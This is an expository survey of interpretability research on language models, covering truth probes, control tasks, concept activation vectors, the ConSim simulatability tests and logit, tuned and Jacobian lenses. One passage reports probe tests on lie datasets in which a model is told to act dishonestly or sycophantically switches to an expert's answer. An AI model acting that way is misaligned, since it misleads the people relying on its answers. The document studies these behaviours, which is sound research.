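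Probes had more persistent difficulty with harder statements. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that the transferred direction did not capture. Probes for arithmetic with two or three operations also did poorly, but Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer those questions, so the 8-billion-parameter model may not have computed the result.

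The fitted direction also depends on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement.

Results on model size are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carry over to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the wording with typos, unusual word order or translation, and found that the same 70-billion-parameter model was the least robust of those they compared.

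The first study kept the probe fixed and changed the statements, whereas Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version. A direction learned from the wrong texts therefore can't explain their poor results. The alterations made true and false statements harder to separate in the hidden states themselves, at least for their probes. Negation didn't have this effect on their main non-linear probe, which supports the view that earlier failures with "not" came from the trained probe.

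Their ranking of models is less reliable. It is based on the slope of a line relating probe performance to how improbable the altered text is, but they report a slope of -1.76 in one place and -0.53 in another for Llama-3.1-8B on the same question set. A typo in a name can also remove the information that makes a statement true or false, and then no model should be expected to separate true statements from false ones.

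*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes from seven datasets that probes do not transfer reliably between tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile this with the more favourable results. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

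The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two sets of lies. In one, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. In the other, which concerned sycophancy, the model answered a science question, then answered it again after reading that an expert preferred a different option. If it switched to the expert's answer, the researchers counted the new answer as a lie. That label is debatable, because people also change their minds when an expert disagrees, and a probe for factual truth needn't react to such a change.

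A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on every one of them, including both sets of lies. So some direction works for all these domains, even though training on a single domain doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues propose that a model has many truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain.

They also show that two probes can give nearly the same scores even when their directions are almost perpendicular. For example, w_A = (1, 5, 0) and w_B = (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04, but their scores are nearly the same if the last two numbers of every hidden state are close to zero. A cosine adjusted for how much the hidden states vary in each direction predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

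### Is the probe reading the concept?

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason in two ways. It may rely on something else in the hidden state that correlates with the concept, such as the association between "Paris" and "France". Or it may have memorised which label belongs to which word.

Hidden correlates are the harder problem because researchers can only rule out the ones they think of. To rule one out, they need texts in which only the correlate or only the concept is present, such as negated statements to separate truth from association. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". They would have needed to include popular misconceptions and obscure truths to do that.

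Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorisation. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and probes for parts of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always an adjective. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then compute:

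selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly everything, so its extra tenth of a point is no reason to prefer it. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

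*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for rewarding pure memorisation and not resembling language. The word "love", for example, always has the same label in the task, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in English. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts reached 74.48 per cent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

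High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but not against the probe detecting a correlate of the property. For example, a probe that detects only how probable a statement is would do well on plain statements about cities and fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it doesn't detect truth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

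Researchers can design a control to target a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain their performance.

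### Changing the direction and watching the output

A probe could read a concept correctly even if the model did not use it. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark gave their models two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third to label. They added the truth direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is:

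effect = (D for false statements after the change - D for false statements) / (D for true statements - D for false statements)

If D is normally 0.6 for true statements and -0.4 for false ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model, after the change, labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones.

They compared two ways of finding the direction. One is the w of an ordinary probe, fitted by logistic regression. The other, which they call mass-mean, subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. These are some of the results:

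| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
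| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the regression direction had far less effect than the mass-mean direction, although both kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. This could happen even in a representation with only two numbers. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (-1, 0), and a statement's topic shifts both numbers by the same amount. Regression cancels the topic's effect by using w = (1, -1). Moving the average false statement along w until its score matches that of the average true statement takes it to (0, -1). The first number, which represents truth here, has moved only halfway from -1 to 1. Moving the average false statement along the mass-mean direction until the scores match takes it to (1, 0).

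The last row of the table is a problem for the claim that these directions represent truth. A direction learned from probable and improbable text, with no facts in it, had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but then the intervention can't distinguish the two very well. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is -0.89, would be a much stricter test.

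Ying and colleagues found smaller effects when they tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. On average, domain-specific directions raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's by 0.05, which increases the ratio itself by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. A direction that detects falsehood across domains may therefore have little to do with how the model selects its answers.

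Researchers can also remove a direction. If u is a vector of length 1, the change is:

h' = h - (u · h) u

If the output changes, the model was using something along u, though perhaps not the concept itself. An unchanged output doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept, because it may be getting the concept from another direction.

Removing the mass-mean direction leaves true and false statements with the same average, so by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. Removing the regression direction does not make the averages equal. In the two-number example, removing (1, -1) leaves averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (-0.5, -0.5), so a new probe can still find a difference. Ying and colleagues removed regression directions one after another and found five that were accurate across domains, but this doesn't mean that the model stores truth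 five times. They judged these removals, and others made with a stricter method, by training new probes, which shows where information about truth remains but not whether the model uses it.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) estimates how a small step along a concept's direction would change a particular output. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which dates from 2018. The researcher collects examples of a concept, such as texts about France, along with random examples, and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, like a probe's w, and is scaled to length 1.

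For one input with activation a, the local score is the derivative of output k along v:

S(a) = ∇h_k(a) · v

Here h_k maps the activation to the output, for instance the probability of "Paris". A positive local score means that moving the activation slightly towards the concept would raise that output. The global score is the share of inputs with a positive local score.

Suppose five inputs have scores of +0.4, +0.1, +0.2, -3.0 and +0.1. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Their mean is -2.2 / 5 = -0.44, which would suggest that the concept lowers the output. TCAV counts signs because derivatives have no natural scale, and one huge value could otherwise decide the result. But the count leaves out how much larger the fourth score is in magnitude than the others, which all have the opposite sign.

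Because the TCAV score ignores the size of the derivative, an irrelevant concept can look important. In the last layer of a two-class classifier, the output is p = sigmoid(w · a + b), and its derivative along v is p(1 - p)(w · v). Since p(1 - p) is always positive, the derivative has the same sign for every input, and the score is exactly 0 or 1 unless w · v is zero. A concept that is almost unrelated to the output, with w · v = 0.001, gets the maximum score. If fitting v to slightly different examples changes w · v to -0.001, the score falls to 0. The same applies to a token's logit in a language model if we take the derivative at the final hidden state and ignore normalisation.

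As a safeguard, TCAV compares its scores with those of vectors trained on random examples, but Schrouff and colleagues show that this check can fail. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where colour was irrelevant to the answer. The network classified every test image correctly, yet TCAV identified colour as a significant influence in two of the three layers.

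### Combining the vectors with integrated gradients

Schrouff and colleagues replace the single derivative with integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Suppose an activation is 4 along the concept's direction and the output is sigmoid(4) = 0.98. The derivative there is only 0.018 because the output is already close to its maximum. The integrated score from a baseline of 0 is 0.48 because the output rises from 0.5 to 0.98 along the path.

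If the baseline is the same activation with an amount λ of the concept removed, the score has a simple form:

score = h_k(a) - h_k(a - λv)

This test removes the concept and measures how much of the output disappears with it. The global score is the mean of these local scores, so a person can compare one input's score directly with the average. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in this mean, as they did for the word "cheap". Vertical bars scored about +50 per cent for the orientation concept and horizontal bars about -50 per cent, so the researchers averaged over one class at a time.

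All the tests used image classifiers, not present-day language models. In the bars experiment, and in another with objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, the researchers knew which concepts each network needed. A good method should give a concept a high score in a network trained to recognise it and a neutral score in a network trained on something else. With sign counting, irrelevant concepts often scored close to 0 or 1 instead of the neutral 0.5. The integrated scores were consistently close to 0 for irrelevant concepts and positive for relevant ones.

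But the new method needs many examples. The contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45 to 15 per cent when the researchers cut the number of examples per dimension of the activation from 30 to 0.1. For a language model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that would mean going from about 123,000 labelled texts to about 410. Results also vary with the baseline.

In the user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures and guessed whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra".

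| What participants saw | Participants | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 69% |
| Global scores | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local scores | 23 | 82% |

Global scores alone did not help. Adding local scores helped a lot overall, but on the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, accuracy rose only from 68 to 74 per cent, which could be due to chance. No group saw local scores alone, so we can't tell from this study whether the global scores added anything to the local ones.

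Another explanation for the 82 per cent is that the local scores partly reveal the answer, because they measure a change in the classifier's output for that same picture. In the sample question that Schrouff and colleagues show, a cross between a zebra and a donkey has a score of zero for every concept, and the classifier's answer was "not zebra". A participant could guess that from the zeros without learning anything about how the classifier uses stripes.

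## Can a reader predict the model from its concepts? The ConSim experiment

Probes and concept activation vectors require concepts chosen in advance. Researchers can instead find concepts in the hidden states and name them afterwards, but they then need to check whether people can learn anything about the model from the named concepts.

### Finding concepts without labels

Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and guesses each person's occupation. A researcher runs it on thousands of biographies, saves one hidden state for each, and stacks them into a matrix A with one row per biography. Software then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

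A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a direction that may stand for a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one biography. If hidden states had three numbers and the software found the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a biography with the hidden state (4, 1, 3) would contain 2 units of the first and 1 unit of the second. Clustering, the main alternative, puts each hidden state into a single group instead of describing it as a mixture.

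The researcher names a direction by looking at the words or texts that activate it most. "Patients", "ward" and "clinic" might suggest the name "hospital care", while "she", "her" and "mother" might suggest "feminine".

The last step is to score how much each concept matters for an output y, such as the logit for "nurse". A common choice multiplies the amount of the concept by the derivative of the output:

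importance_i = u_i × dy/du_i

Suppose each unit of "hospital care" adds 1.5 to the logit for "nurse" and 2 to the logit for "physician", while each unit of "feminine" adds 2 to "nurse" and nothing to "physician". The biography above then scores 5 for "nurse" and 4 for "physician". The same biography written about a man has no "feminine" component, so it scores 3 for "nurse" and 4 for "physician", and the model labels it "physician". Someone who knew these importances could predict that the model will mislabel some male nurses. Averaging the importances over all the biographies the model labels "nurse" gives a global explanation.

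Real classifiers produce equally suspicious concepts. In one example from *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), one of the two concepts that count towards "dentist" has the top words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india".

### LACOAT, HI-Concept and VQLC

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, use concepts to explain single predictions. Their LACOAT method clusters the hidden states of words from the training texts, so "trump" can belong to one cluster as a verb and to another as a family name. For a new text, it uses integrated gradients to pick the tokens that make up half of the total attribution, and a small classifier assigns each token to a cluster. ChatGPT then summarizes what the cluster has in common with the text. The researchers left the model's prediction out of the prompt. When they tried including it, ChatGPT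 linked the text to the predicted label even when that label was wrong.

One test of the clusters was to subtract a cluster's average vector from the hidden state that a sentiment classifier uses for its decision. This flipped 44 per cent of the predictions, compared with 0.14 per cent for a random vector of the same length. But the random vector is a weak baseline. If the members of a cluster are similar, each is close to the average, and subtracting the average leaves very little of the hidden state. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent, close to guessing between two classes. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would be a fairer comparison.

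Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, worry that a concept may correlate with the output without affecting it. Their method, HI-Concept, trains a small network to rebuild hidden states from a set of concepts, and the training rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. One of their global measures is the average change in accuracy when one of the n concepts is missing:

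ΔAcc = (1/n) × sum over i of |Acc(all concepts) - Acc(all except i)|

Acc is the share of texts for which the model makes the same prediction from the rebuilt hidden state as from the original. If Acc is 90 per cent with all three concepts, 75 without "hospital care", 84 without "feminine" and 90 without the third, then ΔAcc, the average drop, is (15 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 7 percentage points.

For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, ΔAcc was 9.5 points with HI-Concept and 4.1 with the best of four alternatives. HI-Concept should do well on this measure because its training rewards almost the same quantity. ΔAcc can give zero to two important concepts that carry the same information.

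*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces VQLC, a method that finds concepts with less memory than LACOAT. LACOAT's clustering compares every pair of hidden states. In the paper's test, it needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 hidden states and failed beyond that. VQLC instead learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that each stand for one concept. An encoder transforms each hidden state, VQLC replaces the result with the nearest vector in the codebook, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original hidden state from that vector. VQLC processed 500,000 hidden states in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, took about seven minutes but needed 17.5 gigabytes.

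Removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's confidence more than removing those of LACOAT or K-means in six of the nine cases in the main comparison, though sometimes by very little (0.726 against 0.722 for LACOAT in one case). Three language models also judged the explanations, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. These judges had been given the model's prediction, so they rated how well an explanation fitted a known answer.

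The people who evaluated LACOAT also said that the concept helped them understand 44 of 50 predictions, while ChatGPT's summary helped with only 17. The CodeQ user study relied partly on such opinions too. These results don't show whether an explanation would help anyone predict what the model does next.

### The ConSim protocol

Simulatability is the degree to which a reader who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new texts, including its errors. Poché and colleagues measure it as:

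score = share of new texts for which the reader's guess equals the model's output

The reader first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. Most versions then show 20 texts with the model's predictions, and some also show which concepts contributed to each prediction. Finally, the reader guesses the model's output for 20 new texts. These texts come without explanations because explanations could give away the answers, as the local scores may have done in the zebra study.

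For each set of 40 texts, the researchers chose 20 that the model had classified correctly and 20 that it had got wrong, then divided them at random between the two stages. A reader who always gave the true occupation would therefore score about 50 per cent. To do much better, the reader has to predict the model's mistakes.

The texts came from four datasets: biographies from ten occupations, two collections of film reviews, and tweets labelled with one of four emotions. The classifiers were DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B, plus versions of the first two whose hidden states contain no negative numbers. One of the five methods for finding concepts, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), needs this because it only allows concepts to add up, never to cancel. The others were:

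- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions
- sparse autoencoders
- principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), which both pack as much of the variation as possible into a few directions

One baseline used the same prompts without explanations. Another skipped the search for concepts and treated each number in the hidden state as a concept.

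In most experiments, the reader was GPT-4o-mini. The prompts listed the five words that activated each concept most and marked the concept's importance with one or two plus or minus signs. More than 23,000 prompts cost about $7, far less than a study of this size with people would.

### Which concepts helped

Scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared methods in pairs, under otherwise identical conditions. These are the results against the baseline without explanations, with a tie counting as half a win:

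| Source of the concepts | Wins against no explanation | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 65% | 7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 57% | 3.9 |
| ICA | 57% | 3.5 |
| Single numbers in the hidden state | 53% | 2.1 |
| PCA | 47% | -1.8 |
| SVD | 44% | -2.8 |

NMF ranked first overall, and explanations based on PCA and SVD were worse than no explanation. The gains varied a lot, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 points, so even NMF often failed to help in individual settings.

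NMF's lead is also smaller than it appears in the table, because NMF could run only on the two modified classifiers. Under the same conditions, it beat single numbers by 1.0 point, and on the modified DistilBERT, single numbers ranked first. The modification passes each number separately through a function that replaces negative values with zero. As with neurons in a feed-forward block, this makes the individual numbers more likely to mean something on their own.

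NMF also ranked first when Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o-mini as the reader in a smaller set of experiments. PCA, SVD and no explanation were the bottom three with all three readers.

### Hidden class names

In half of the prompt types, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader couldn't simply classify the biographies from its own knowledge. Nearly all the benefit of the explanations came from these prompts. For the three best methods, the average gains were:

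| Information added to the prompt | Gain with real class names | Gain with hidden class names |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanation, no examples | 1.7 | 15.0 |
| Global explanation, with examples | -0.3 | 5.8 |
| Global and local explanations, with examples | -0.5 | 4.4 |

Each row compares results with explanations to results from the same prompt without them. The researchers suspect that, with real class names, GPT-4o-mini ignored the concepts and solved the task directly. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this, since the printed version begins "You are a classifier" and instructs the model to give the class of each sample, not to predict another model's output.

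The 15-point gain doesn't show that the reader learned how the model works, either. Without examples or explanations, a reader can't know which occupation "Class_0" is, but the concepts can reveal it. In the printed prompt, nine of the ten occupations have a concept whose top words include the occupation's name. For instance, the concept for "nurse" lists "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing". Once the reader matches the labels to the occupations, it can go back to classifying biographies.

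*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an explanation containing only the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon" when the model predicts "surgeon". With Qwen-3.5-9B as the reader, this explanation was nearly useless when class names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. The ranking with hidden names may therefore mostly reflect how clearly each method's words reveal the class.

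They ran these experiments with Interpreto, a software library for transformers that includes attribution methods, concept-based methods and the original ConSim test. Besides Qwen, they used Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B as readers. They also tested attributions and written justifications.

When class names were visible, concepts raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi by only about one to three points, and Llama did worse with explanations than without. On several datasets, readers scored above 70 per cent when they knew only the task and the class names. Since half of the model's predictions were wrong, these readers must have matched at least 40 per cent of its errors without any information about the model. Perhaps some of the texts are misleading or mislabelled, and different models make the same mistakes on them.

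On one of the film-review datasets, the readers mostly gave the correct sentiment, so they agreed with the model only about half the time. Telling the readers to imitate another classifier "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers did worse without explanations.

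### Language models in place of people

Poché and colleagues (2025) offer little evidence that a language model is a fair stand-in for a person. They cite De Bona and colleagues, who found that results from language models correlated with those from people, but they acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. The agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini models doesn't settle whether people would, because language models learn from similar texts and may share the same tendencies. In the 2026 experiments, Qwen, Gemma and Phi gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time.

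There are also reasons to expect people to respond differently from language models. The printed prompt describes 15 concepts with up to five words each, and a full prompt adds 20 biographies with predictions. A person would struggle to keep all this in mind, whereas a language model can process it at once. But someone who knows less about the subject than a language model might gain more from an explanation.

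The results could therefore help researchers decide which explanations to test on people, which is roughly how Poché and colleagues present them. They are not good evidence that people find NMF's concepts more useful than those of other methods. Stronger models might also make better use of explanations than the models used as readers in the 2026 experiments, which had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step.

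### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

Even a perfect simulatability score wouldn't prove that an explanation describes the model's computation. Suppose the test biographies that mention patients are exactly the ones that contain the word "she". A reader who believes the model relies on the concept "feminine" will correctly predict "nurse" each time, even if the model relies only on words about hospitals. An accurate explanation can also score poorly because it is too complicated for the reader to use.

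ConSim's scores correlated moderately with four measures of faithfulness (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46). These measures mostly reflect how well the concepts preserve the hidden states or the outputs, and they don't establish that the model uses the concepts as described.

In a stricter version, counterfactual simulation, the reader predicts how the output will change when the text changes. In the example, the researcher would replace "she" with "he". If the reader expects "physician" but the model still answers "nurse", the explanation was wrong. A correct prediction would show that the output depends on the pronoun. To show that the model represents "feminine" along the direction the software found, the researcher would still need an intervention like the ones on truth directions.

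## Reading hidden states as words: from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Directions in the hidden states have no built-in names. Probes get their names from labelled texts, and the directions found by the methods tested in ConSim get theirs from the words that activate them most. Every language model also contains a table that links directions to words, called the unembedding matrix. The model uses this table only on the last hidden state, but several methods also apply it to earlier ones.

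### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate hidden state h as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, written here with one row per token, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The researcher reads the few highest-scoring tokens. The method requires no labels or training.

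The logit lens can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a late hidden state is already close to the final one. *U-Space* (2026) describes the method as replacing the remaining layers with the identity, as if they changed nothing. This approximation is bad in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to align with W_U.

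Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is "Mars", the logit lens shows both words in the upper layers. Below layer 58 it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (Their layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.)

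The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues presented in 2023, learns a correction for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to bring the result as close as possible to the model's actual output distribution. The tuned lens therefore predicts the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, but that doesn't make it a good description of the hidden state. On the Mars prompt, its top word is "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" never comes first. In the first third of the model, A_l barely differs from the identity. Nearly all of the advantage over the logit lens comes from b_l, which is the same for every text.

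Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Nanda argues that a trained correction picks up correlations. If a hidden state contains "basketball", the correction learns to predict what the last layer usually contains in such cases, including things the model has not yet computed.

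### From many derivatives to one map

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also corrects each layer, but it takes the correction from the model's own derivatives. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and, by way of attention, can reach the final hidden state at position t and at every later position t'. If δ is small, the effect is approximately linear:

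change in h_(final,t') ≈ [∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(l,t)] δ

The derivative in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final state for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. Because the model isn't linear, the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt and between pairs of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

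J_l = average over t, t' ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(l,t)

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Each passage has 8,256 pairs of positions with t' ≥ t, so J_l averages about eight million Jacobians. The result is one matrix for each layer, and the reading is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

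We can do the calculation by hand with a small example. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary is "France", "China" and "the", with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, -1) in W_U. The final layer stores France in the first number and China in the second, but a middle layer stores them in the reverse order. At that middle layer, a prompt about champagne produces h = (1, 7).

The normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, here sqrt((1 + 49) / 2) = 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). The logit lens therefore gives "France" a logit of 0.2, "China" 1.4 and "the" -1.6. After the softmax, "China" has the highest probability, 0.74.

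Now suppose there are only two Jacobians to average:

J_A = [0, 1; 1, -1]

J_B = [0, 1; 1, 1]

J = [0, 1; 1, 0]

The semicolons separate rows. Multiplying J by h gives (7, 1), which becomes (1.4, 0.2) after normalisation, and "France" comes first:

| Matrix applied to h | Result before normalisation | France | China | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | (1, 7) | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
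| J_A | (7, -6) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| J_B | (7, 8) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Average (J-lens) | (7, 1) | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

### What the averaging keeps and drops

J_B might come from a prompt whose correct answer is a country other than the one described. In that context, a hidden state that represents France makes the model more likely to output "China", while in the context of J_A it makes "China" less likely. These two effects cancel in the average, leaving the state's tendency to make the model output "France".

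With LIME or CodeQ, researchers explain many inputs and then combine the explanations, whereas with the J-lens they average the derivatives once and then apply the same matrix to every text. A reading is still about one hidden state on one prompt, but it shows what such a state does in general, not what the model is doing with it on that prompt. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, even after averaging, the lens still gives the direction in which a small step raises each token's score fastest, on average over contexts.

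However, the derivation has a gap, because a derivative describes small changes and the lens multiplies J_l by the whole hidden state, which isn't small. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) partly justifies this step by connecting the average Jacobian to the best linear readout. It also shows how the two diverge when the hidden states aren't Gaussian or the model is strongly non-linear.

In one experiment, the lens didn't display information that the model used. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readings, and an intervention that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the prompt asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and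 the model answered 46. The same intervention changed the answer to 65.

Averaging could explain this if the information that controls line breaks rarely leads the model to output a number. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The model may instead store the length in a form that doesn't correspond to any single word.

The lens can also display information that the model isn't using. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to continue the text or to answer questions about it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states changed the model's answers (for example, it gave the country's old currency as "Franc" instead of "Peseta"), but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

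### Swapping two concepts

A word's rank in the J-lens depends on the dot product of h with that word's lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J_l. (Neither the softmax nor dividing by the root mean square changes the order.) A lens vector therefore works like the w of a linear probe, except that it requires no labeled texts. As with probes, researchers have to change the hidden state to find out whether the model uses the direction.

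To exchange two concepts, the software finds the combination of their lens vectors closest to h, swaps the two coefficients and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In the example, the lens vectors are (0, 1) for "France" and (1, 0) for "China". The state (1, 7) has coefficients of 7 for France and 1 for China, so the swap turns it into (7, 1), which the lens reads as "China".

Gurnee and colleagues used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

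Swapping "spider" for another concept might change the answer directly, if the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model, which suggests that the model computes the answer from those concepts. On some of the prompts Nanda looked at in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well, so in those cases the concept swap may be changing the answer directly.

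Another experiment tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Swapping France for China, for example, should make the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40 per cent) succeeded at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

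### A small share of the hidden state

In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all vectors that can be made by adding a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. Without the limit on how many can be added, J-space would include every hidden state, because a model has more tokens than its hidden states have dimensions.

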